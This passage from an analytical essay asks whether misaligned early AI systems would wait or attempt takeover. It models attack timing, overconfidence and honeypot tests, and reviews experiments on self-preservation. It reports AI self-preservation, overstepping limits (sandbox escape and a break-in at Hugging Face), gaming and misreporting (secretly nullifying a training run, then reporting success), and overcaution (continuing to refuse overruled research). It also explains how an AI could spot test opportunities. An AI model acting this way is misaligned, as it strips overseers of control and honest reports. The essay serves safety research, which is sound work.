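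| More copies | The copies share the goal, but may compete if it refers to the individual copy | Low to moderate |
| Retrained weights | Training may replace the goal | High |
| A separately built successor | The successor may have another goal and attack the original | High |

A commenter on the forum version of Salib's paper imagined being a mind running on a computer. The commenter would happily accept faster processors or a built-in calculator, but would hesitate to alter the core algorithms. The safe additions might then make the mind clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe too. Another commenter listed better models of the world and narrow AIs that act as "fingers" as further additions, and expected such additions to take an AI well above human level.

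Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, and suggested limiting his claim to those that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in a model's goals. He suspects the safer ones are less likely to transform what an AI can do. He may be right, but an early AI system might become much more dangerous just by running a hundred times as many copies of itself, if it could get the hardware without anyone noticing. In the paper, Salib says people would have a better chance of discovering an AI that had to build a chip factory, but one that rented or stole computing power would be harder to spot.

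An AI that wants to maximize how much metal it bends itself would gain nothing from making a copy with the same self-centered goal. Salib expects goals like this to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. A commenter proposed deleting each copy once it finished its task, but if premise 1 is true, a copy with a self-centered goal would have a reason to resist deletion.

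Salib also argues that an AI retraining itself in small steps couldn't count on restoring a backup if its goal began to change, because the changed AI would want to keep the new goal. The original could leave an unchanged copy in charge, but that copy would have to judge whether a more capable system was hiding its goals, which is the same problem developers face with AI today.

### How sure the AI would have to be

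An AI doesn't need certainty that its successor will share its goal. In the invented figures used earlier, an AI's goal had a 60% chance of success if nothing disturbed the AI, 90% if a stronger AI with the same goal took over, and 5% if a system with an unrelated goal replaced it. If *c* is the chance that the successor shares the goal, building it is worthwhile when

90*c* + 5(1 − *c*) > 60

which means that *c* must be above about 65%. An AI in this position could reasonably hold back if it knew no reliable way to align a successor.

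But suppose that a rival is likely to win if the AI does nothing, so the AI has only a 30% chance of achieving its goal. It should then build the successor if *c* is above 29%. In the earlier figures, an AI that expects people to delete every copy of it had a 10% chance, so even a 6% chance of a like-minded successor is enough to justify building one. Fear of removal could therefore drive an AI to improve itself recklessly, as well as to attack early.

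An AI with a simple goal might find it easier to pass that goal on than an AI with complicated, humane values. If so, Salib's argument would apply more strongly to well-meaning systems than to dangerous ones. But even a simple goal may be hard to locate in a trained network. Either way, an AI that learned to align its successors would align them with its own goals, so its success would not protect people if those goals were misaligned.

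### Whether takeover is easier than self-improvement

If making a stronger AI with the same goals is difficult, an AI might be able to seize power first. KvmanThinking (2025) raised this possibility on LessWrong in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*. An AI that alters its own weights risks ending up with goals it would now reject. Avoiding that would take extreme cleverness, and an AI that clever could presumably take over the world without improving itself.

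One commenter agreed that an AI could probably take over before it could build a stronger AI that perfectly shared its values, but said this wouldn't save anyone, because if AIs become clever enough to improve themselves, their makers will have them do so. That seems right, and it is the most serious objection to Salib's prediction of a plateau. Salib partly concedes it with his phrase about AIs having their way.

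Another commenter pointed out that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor because they want to preserve their goals, the last one will still build it. Even if each of 100 AIs independently had a 99% chance of refusing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one went ahead. KvmanThinking replied that almost any AI with goals would want to keep them. The commenter answered that one of today's AI agents, asked to speed up a piece of chip software, will test the software carefully but is very unlikely to ask whether someone will use it to train a competitor.

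If developers are the ones improving AI, an AI that refuses to improve itself gets no stronger while it waits. According to the waiting model from the previous section, such an AI should act immediately, unless it thinks failure would be much worse than replacement. So if AIs accept Salib's argument and developers keep improving AI anyway, the argument could make restraint less attractive to an early AI. Such an AI might also take the smaller risk of secretly sabotaging work on its successor.

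### How models behave when they work on other models

AI companies already use their models to build later ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, its developer. Claude has therefore probably had many chances to object to working on its successors.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The researchers put three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, and gave them tasks such as writing training data or choosing monitors for another model. In some versions, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. Two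 of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused openly, generally because of the research's purpose. For example, they objected to research that would reduce models' autonomy or that contributed directly to their own training. The researchers acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

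*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did find hidden sabotage. In one simulation, an AI agent had objected to a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and its managers had overruled it. In the agent's role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run, it secretly made the training change ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The ten other models never did in 200 runs, though several intervened openly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce such behavior, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

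The researchers also asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the instructions attached that consequence to the opposite label, it was wrong 17% of the time. Several Claude models still gave false labels in 4 to 27% of cases when they could decline to answer. Models from other companies did this much less, but the transcripts all concerned values that Claude models are likely to defend.

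This is probably the closest evidence for Salib's first claim, because the models tried to stop training from changing the values of later models. It supports premise 1 if an AI counts its goals as itself. It gives little sign that the models wanted their own weights to survive, since they were trying to preserve their refusal to assist surveillance or distress other AIs.

Compliance is harder to interpret. A model with no lasting goals would help build its successor because it had nothing to protect, and Anthropic claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals. But a model would also help if it expected its successor to share its goals, or if it feared replacement but thought that refusing would lead to retraining. The self-preservation argument predicts the restraint in this last case. Routine compliance therefore doesn't refute premise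 1, although it counts against the idea that today's models will halt AI progress to protect themselves.

### The speed of progress and the length of the wait

Caution restrains a misaligned AI only while it is too weak to be confident of winning, so how long that restraint lasts depends largely on the speed of progress. Progress in 2026 has been fast by most measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests can measure. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no sign of progress levelling off so far.

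Progress could be slower because people still do part of the work. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the most a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If AIs did four fifths of a project ten times as fast and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole project would go only about 3.6 times as fast. Shortages of energy or chips could also slow progress. *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a theoretical paper from 2017, argues that there are important limits to how much an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself.

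These limits make an overnight leap less likely, but progress could still be very rapid. A project that goes 3.6 times as fast does more than three years' work in one, and AIs may take over much of the reviewing too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes Anthropic's risk assessment for overlooking the chance that AI research speeds up substantially before AIs can do all of it.

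The waiting model shows why the speed of improvement matters. Suppose again that a misaligned AI starts with a 5% chance of success, that people remove it or change its goals at a rate of 8% a month, and that its chance of success grows more slowly as it nears 100%. The AI benefits from this growth whether it improves itself or developers upgrade it without changing its goal.

| Doubling time at the start | Chance of success when it attacks | Months of restraint | Chance that it ever takes over |
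|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 6 months | 31% | 18 | 7% |
| 3 months | 65% | 15 | 19% |
| 1 month | 88% | 7 | 50% |

If this AI's chance of success grows very slowly, it has no reason to wait, so it attacks immediately and usually fails. Once growth is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile, faster growth leads the AI to wait for better odds, but it also reaches them sooner. When its chance of success initially doubles every month, the AI holds back for only seven months, and people have about a 44% chance of removing it or changing its goals before it attacks. When its chance initially doubles every six months, they have about a 77% chance.

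## Misjudged odds and suspected tests

In the waiting model, the AI knows its exact chance of success and how fast that chance grows. A real AI would have to estimate both, and might do so badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how likely they were to complete their tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

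An error of that size could lead even a strongly risk-averse AI to gamble. The most cautious AI in the earlier tables, with the value *w*/(1 + *w*), refuses any takeover attempt with less than even odds. If its real chance of success were 22% but it believed the chance was 77%, it would attack, and people would probably delete it. Premise 3 is true of this AI, but it would attack because it underestimates the danger.

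### The most overconfident AI acts first

The blogger titotal built simple simulations of such mistakes in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024). The title refers to a video-game player who charges into battle while his team is still planning, which gets them all killed. In the first simulation, a thousand misaligned AIs are secretly preparing to attack. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, but has to guess that figure. The guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds are within two years of the right answer, but the first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, it most often comes at about 7.5 years.

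The timing of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. An AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, so a single AI has a 50% chance of waiting long enough. The chance that ten AIs all wait long enough is only 1 in 1,024. Among a thousand AIs, the lowest guess is usually more than three standard deviations below the average, so the accuracy of a typical AI has little effect on when the first attack happens.

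*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a similar effect among well-meaning people. If each member of a group can launch a project alone, on their own judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should. An AI that knew about this effect could allow for it. If it felt ready to act after four years and saw a thousand similar AIs still waiting, it should suspect that it had made a mistake. But misaligned AIs would hide their plans, so the AI might not know that the others were waiting.

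In another simulation, developers release better and better AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early. The early models judge worst and have a head start, so they usually attack before the later, better ones can.

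Titotal did find a case in which the first AI to attack is ready. This happens with a late model if releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one, and the guesses become extremely accurate. The early models are still overconfident, but even their lowest guesses are several decades long. If the preparation needed starts at 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again. A sudden leap in ability would also break the pattern of premature attacks, because a single AI could go from harmless to unbeatable before any weaker one had attacked.

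These results are evidence against the claim that early AI systems will avoid risky actions. They are weaker evidence against the claim that such systems pose no *existential* threat, because an AI that attacks with a fraction of the preparation it needs will probably lose, like the desperate AIs in Sotala's scenario.

### Errors that AIs share

The simulations draw every guess independently, but real AIs' guesses would be correlated. A thousand copies of one model would make nearly the same guess from the same information, and models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.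 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions about events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

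The next table repeats the first simulation with correlated guesses, keeping the average at ten years and the standard deviation at two.

| Correlation between guesses | Average time of first attack | Chance that no AI attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 4.2 years | practically zero |
| 0.77 | 6.9 years | 4% |
| 0.95 | 8.6 years | 23% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

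With Spiro's figure, the first attack is still premature in nearly every run, but by about three years instead of six or seven. But when the shared part of the guess is too low, many AIs attack at around the same time, and hundreds of copies acting together are more dangerous to people than one acting alone.

An AI could also add a safety margin to its guess. If each of the thousand independent AIs waited 6.4 years longer than it thought necessary, there would be an even chance that none attacked too soon. Titotal sees no reason to expect every AI to be so risk-averse that it waits for 99.999% certainty, and a single exception is enough for an early attack. A long wait is also risky for an AI, because people may retrain or replace it in the meantime.

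Developers' safeguards have the opposite effect. Monitoring is best at stopping clumsy attempts, so the first attempt that gets past it may come from an AI that plans much better than the most overconfident one. If safeguards hold for a long time and then fail, that AI could have a good chance of winning.

### Whether a capable AI would know its odds

The commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about how rational the first AI able to take over would be. Other forum writers have argued about whether it would be overconfident. Some think a dangerous AI must already have succeeded at many difficult things, would notice after a few failures that its estimates were too high, and could lower them. Their opponents point out that the most successful people are often not the best at judging probabilities, and that an AI can correct its estimates only where it can safely find out the right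 answers.

Experiments give some support to both sides. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine coding jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could turn any job down. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth job, despite having seen its earlier failures. But several, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer jobs and made much more money.

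The models' choices were roughly rational given what they believed about their chances. Many were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence made them accept far fewer jobs. Premise 3 predicts this behavior. Most of the bad decisions came from bad estimates. However, the stakes were only a few imaginary dollars, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at computer tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its own by 38 to 41. On the harder set of tasks, every model lowered its prediction, but by less than its real success rate fell.

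Training can reduce the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In two text-based environments, a small agent trained this way learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without performing any worse. It did not clearly learn to predict which of its attempts at the same task would fail. That ability is closer to what an AI would need to choose when to attack.

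Such training also requires outcomes to learn from, and an AI can attempt thousands of coding tasks but not thousands of takeovers. By the time an AI becomes dangerous, it may therefore have lost its general overconfidence but still be a poor judge of whether a takeover would succeed. It could as easily underestimate its chances as overestimate them. But an AI that underestimates them won't make an attempt, so the mistakes people see will mostly be overestimates.

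### Opportunities that may be tests

An AI that knows it could be wrong has a reason to find out more before it acts. Suppose the *w*/(1 + *w*) AI thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Attacking now is worth 0.5 to it, the same as restraint. If it could safely wait to learn which figure was right, it would attack only if its chance was 90%, and that plan is worth 0.7.

The AI would also want to know whether the opportunity is real. Developers can show an AI what looks like a chance to escape or seize power, such as an unguarded password, and watch what it does. The attempt can't succeed in a test, and developers may retrain or delete an AI that makes it. If *t* is the probability that the opportunity is a test, and *p* is the chance of success if it is real, the AI's overall chance is (1 − *t*)*p*. With *p* at 90%, the three AIs from the earlier tables hold back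 when *t* is above these levels:

| Value of *w* units | Suspicion needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| *w* | 99.9999% |
| √*w* | 99.9% |
| *w*/(1 + *w*) | 44% |

Testing therefore deters an already cautious AI far more easily than a reckless one. The figures are based on the assumption that failing a test is no worse for the AI than failing in reality.

Some AI researchers have proposed making an AI doubt whether its world is real. Developers would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. When it reached the real world, it might suspect that it was in another simulation and leave people alone.

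Yudkowsky and Soares's *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a smart AI would easily recognize reality. The real world is big enough to contain both a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If a superintelligent AI made a trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day, and developers could hardly fake those. The AI could also check how much computing power it really had by factoring an enormous number. To defeat that check, developers would have to tamper with the AI's thoughts, and anyone who understood its mind that well could probably give it safe goals instead.

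The AI might still slightly suspect that unknown beings are simulating the entire universe. But according to If Anyone Builds It, the AI would have no particular reason to think those beings want it to be kind to people. It could just as easily imagine beings who would be upset if it spared people.

These replies work well against the idea of faking a world, but much less well against the idea of faking an opportunity. An AI can be sure that the world is real and still not know whether a password is bait, because using the password may be the only way to find out. The replies also concern a superintelligence with access to stock markets and vast computing power. An early AI system might see only the files and messages it needs for one task.

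The AI's remaining doubt depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose an AI meets 99 tests for every real opportunity, so *t* starts at 99%. It then notices a detail that appears in 90% of real opportunities but only 1% of tests. This lowers *t* to 52%, and the *w*/(1 + *w*) AI still holds back. A second, independent detail of the same kind lowers *t* to about 1%, and the AI attacks. Even many tests therefore give little protection if they share a few telltale flaws. Developers also can't fake every stage of a takeover equally well. They can easily plant a password, but an AI that already controlled several countries' power grids would have little reason to think it was in a test.

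An AI could also make the opposite mistake and take a real computer network for a test. It may then think that breaking in will harm nobody, or that its examiners want it to try. *What current AI systems do when their continuation is at risk* covers how often models notice tests and describes some real incidents.

### Whether a failed attempt would make people safer

If an overconfident AI attacks and loses, titotal thinks the failed attack could protect people from better-prepared AIs. Shocking events have changed policy before, even when they killed relatively few people. The Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power for decades, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to lasting changes in airport security. If there were several AI attacks, titotal expects drastic measures would have so much support that governments might ban AI development altogether. An even earlier warning could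 come from people using AI to rob a vault or topple a small government, because those goals are easier than conquering the world.

An AI that is very bad at judging its chances will probably be bad at attacking too. Titotal accepts that people might laugh off a single feeble attempt, but not a series of increasingly strong ones. The essayist Gwern is more pessimistic, and calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 the Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, threatened some of its users. People who knew it couldn't carry out the threats found them funny, its developers treated them as a bug to patch, and people got used to them. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, which often follow many near misses that people ignored because nothing bad had happened yet.

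People might also fail to realize that an AI was responsible. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines an AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators discover the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. The post concludes that a disaster warns only those who already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to persuade people beforehand.

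If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* makes a similar case using the COVID pandemic. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts had worried about it for years and many people thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. After an AI disaster, companies could likewise argue that the AI had been too stupid and that they should build a smarter one. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, by contrast, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers don't understand their models nearly as well, so they usually just retrain a model until it misbehaves less often.

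One commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* thinks accidents are useful mainly as evidence for engineers, who can study real failures in detail as air-crash investigators do. The Apollo comparison is a reason to doubt this, but researchers could at least reproduce a failed attempt and test their monitoring against it. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a small disaster could lead to a harsh crackdown if officials already wanted one. Its example is the American government, which used the September 11 attacks as a reason to invade Iraq, a country that had little to do with them.

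*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that people should plan in advance how they will respond to warnings, especially ambiguous ones. It notes that early writers on AI safety often expected no meaningful warning at all. That looks less likely now that AI is developing gradually and models are much better at some tasks than others.

A clear warning could also be dangerous. If one copy of a model attempted a takeover, developers would have good reason to shut down all the copies, since the others would probably share its goals. The other copies could work this out too. In a story by titotal, news of one AI's crimes prompts several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs to attack at once, because they expect people to discover them next. Restraint would no longer be safer for those AIs, so even the cautious ones might attack before people could act on the warning.

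## What current AI systems do when their continuation is at risk

Since 2025, researchers have tested real language models in a milder version of the situation the AIs face in titotal's story. They tell a model that it will soon be shut down or replaced, then record what it does. The models sometimes resist, but it is much less clear that they do so because they want to survive. Most of the experiments are also poor tests of how cautious the models are.

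### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of AI. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of simple questions in more than 100,000 trials. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next question would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task.

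Palisade then tried stricter instructions. The strictest, in its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, told the model that it must allow the shutdown, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance generally fell but didn't disappear. Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing orders, than in the user's message. That would be odd if the models were protecting themselves, since shutdown would be equally bad for them in both cases.

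Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply unsure which instruction to follow. They built a similar test and ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a model as compliant only if it asked for the next question at once and so accepted the shutdown, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

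| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down now that the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over at least 500 episodes.

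When Gemini did not comply, its actions were mostly fairly careful. In such cases without a warning, it usually tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read what the script would do, which protects the work and hardly endangers the model. With a warning, it complied far more often, but in some of the remaining episodes it tried to disable the script. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it mentioned in its reasoning the need to finish the task, or at least to keep its unsubmitted answers.

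The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a "survival drive" does, though they don't rule one out. Their results limit how strong it could be. If Gemini resisted in 0.3% of episodes under the clearest instructions, 1,000 episodes would pass without any resistance only about 5% of the time. That limit applies only to one test and one wording of the instructions, and Palisade's own strict instructions worked less well when the team tried them.

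These results fit Bostrom's account of survival as an instrumental goal. While questions remain unanswered, a shutdown makes the model less likely to finish them, so *p* − *q* is positive and the model has some reason to resist. Once the models had handed in their answers, *p* − *q* was zero, and they complied every time. Telling a model to put the shutdown first changes what it is trying to do, so resisting no longer helps. An agent that strongly valued survival for its own sake should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped, but none of the three models did.

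Commenters under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disagreed about how reassuring this is. One thought the models probably recognize that avoiding shutdown would help, but for now prioritize explicit instructions. Developers can use such instructions to forbid individual harmful shortcuts, but they can't list them all. One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher considered the experiment evidence of the narrow kind only. The commenter answered that an AI that works out in every session that survival is useful is about as dangerous as one that always values survival.

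This distinction matters for premise 1 because an AI with only narrow self-preservation stops caring about its existence when its task ends. It can resist people during the task, but the prospect of being deleted afterwards gives it no reason to behave well.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the shutdown conflicted with a goal the model had acquired in training rather than from a prompt. One of the researchers expected the model to resist more strongly. Testing this would come closer to the situation of a misaligned early AI system.

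*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that people have read too much into the Palisade experiments. It distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist even when this leads to existential catastrophe, unless people intervene substantially. It suggests that, apart from one model, most of Palisade's results might well be evidence against widespread resistance. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether models given clear instructions would resist again if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault.

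### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

In 2025 Anthropic ran simulations in which a model worked as an agent inside a fictional company and had the opportunity to harm it. In one, the model learned that the company was about to replace it and that an executive involved in the change was having an affair. Models from every major provider in the study showed at least some willingness to do things like blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, but at the time it knew of no such case outside experiments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account.

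One version of the blackmail test is better evidence of self-preservation than the shutdown tests. Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement, NALA, had exactly the same priorities and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage quoted under the Google DeepMind post. An AI that cared only about its goal should have welcomed NALA, like the AI in the earlier table that gains from a stronger successor.

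The models' reasoning suggests several explanations. Some reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Some doubted the claim about NALA's priorities because they couldn't check it, which a purely goal-driven agent might also do. Others simply made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical", or made up rules that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup. Human Progress's explanation, that the model was acting out a role from human writing, is also hard to rule out, because an executive with a secret and a machine facing replacement make a familiar story.

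A model that is about to be replaced has little to lose, so its threshold in the decision rule is close to zero. Even an extremely cautious AI that wanted to survive would try blackmail, despite the risk that the victim would report it. Like the shutdown tests, the blackmail experiments therefore test premise 1, that the AI wants to continue, but not premise 3, that it avoids danger *when a safer course is open*, because the scenario removes the safer course.

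In a more recent experiment, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, including Dawn Song, put AI models in situations where they could prevent another model from being shut down. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behavior overall.

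A separate Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed or sabotaged anything to preserve *themselves* unless the prompt stressed how important their goals were, which businesses' prompts almost never do. Song told Fortune that her prompts didn't contain such language either, so this explanation doesn't cover her results. A wish to survive doesn't explain them well either, because the model in danger was not the one acting, and self-preservation gives a model no obvious reason to take the risk of sabotaging another's shutdown. Perhaps the models had learned to help a partner, or to imitate stories in which loyal friends rescue each other.

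### When a model suspects a test

Gemini's reasoning often included the suspicion that Google DeepMind's shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers used another copy of Gemini to classify the reasoning, and people checked a sample of the classifications. Without a warning, Gemini failed to comply in about 930 episodes, and the suspicion appeared in 33% of them (about 310). With a warning, it failed to comply in about 160 episodes, and the suspicion appeared in 89% of them (about 140).

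One of the researchers compared Gemini's situation to an escape room in which a player spots the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Most players would assume that the puzzle was to get the key without ending the game. Gemini likewise had some reason to think that the challenge was to get around the shutdown notice, because the maths problems were very easy and the notice was dramatic.

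In the previous section, suspicion made an AI hold back. Here, it seems to have accompanied less obedience, because the model thought its examiners wanted sabotage. Developers who use such tests to deter an AI might therefore encourage the behavior they want to prevent. The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers measured suspicion in the episodes where Gemini didn't comply, but without the figure for the episodes where it did, nobody can tell whether suspicious episodes were more likely to end in resistance.

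Good behavior is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The model may comply because it believes nobody will really wipe it, so its compliance doesn't show what it would do if the threat were real. The Google DeepMind researchers make this point about their own results.

### Gambles with money and gambles with survival

Researchers can also study caution by offering models gambles, as Barkan and colleagues did with their coding jobs. But even a perfectly consistent agent's choices about small sums only weakly predict its choices about large ones.

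Suppose that one model values *w* dollars at √*w* and another values them at *w*/(1,000,000 + *w*). Each then makes two choices:

| Choice | Model with √*w* | Model with *w*/(1,000,000 + *w*) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain, or a 60% chance of $200 | takes the $100 | gambles |
| $10 million for certain, or a 60% chance of $1 billion | gambles | takes the $10 million |

A researcher who had seen only the first choice would misidentify the cautious model. Predicting whether an AI would gamble on a takeover requires knowing how it values outcomes ranging from what people would let it have to control of the world. Nobody can offer a model real stakes that large, and if the stakes are imaginary, it may just write what a sensible person would say.

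A model may also value its continuation very differently from money. It could refuse every bad bet with dollars, because training rewarded good financial reasoning, yet place no value on continuing to run. It would then look risk-averse in tests with money, but the threat of deletion would not deter it from anything.

A better experiment would vary the model's chance of staying in use if it behaves well. Researchers could tell a model that this chance is 95% if it does nothing, and offer it an unauthorized action with a 50% chance of making it permanently safe and a 50% chance of getting it deleted. They could repeat the test with a 5% chance of staying in use. An AI that cared only about surviving would refuse the gamble in the first case and accept it in the second. An obedient AI would refuse both times, and an AI that treated the test as a puzzle might accept both times. In the shutdown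 and blackmail experiments, the threat was close to certain unless the model interfered, so a cautious AI and a reckless one would have acted in much the same way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents took a large risk in the real world without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but some of them got past the controls, found one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, comparable in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the activity.

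OpenAI let two METR researchers, including Cotra, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of the research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

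The attack began with some tasks that were impossible because the vulnerability the agent had to use could not do what the task required. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. This is probably partly because agents with easier tasks finished and didn't need help.

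Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject improperly obtained answers. Although OpenAI was not using such a scorer, the agents spent days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

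METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
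| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or other agents' records in about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR thinks many agents already knew their tasks had no legitimate solution, which makes its own account more convincing. But it also says the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the classifications in detail.

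Neither account gives survival as a motive. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which required submitting an answer, and submitting ended their run. Several noted in their reasoning that they would not be around afterwards. An agent that wanted above all to keep running would have had a reason to delay submitting.

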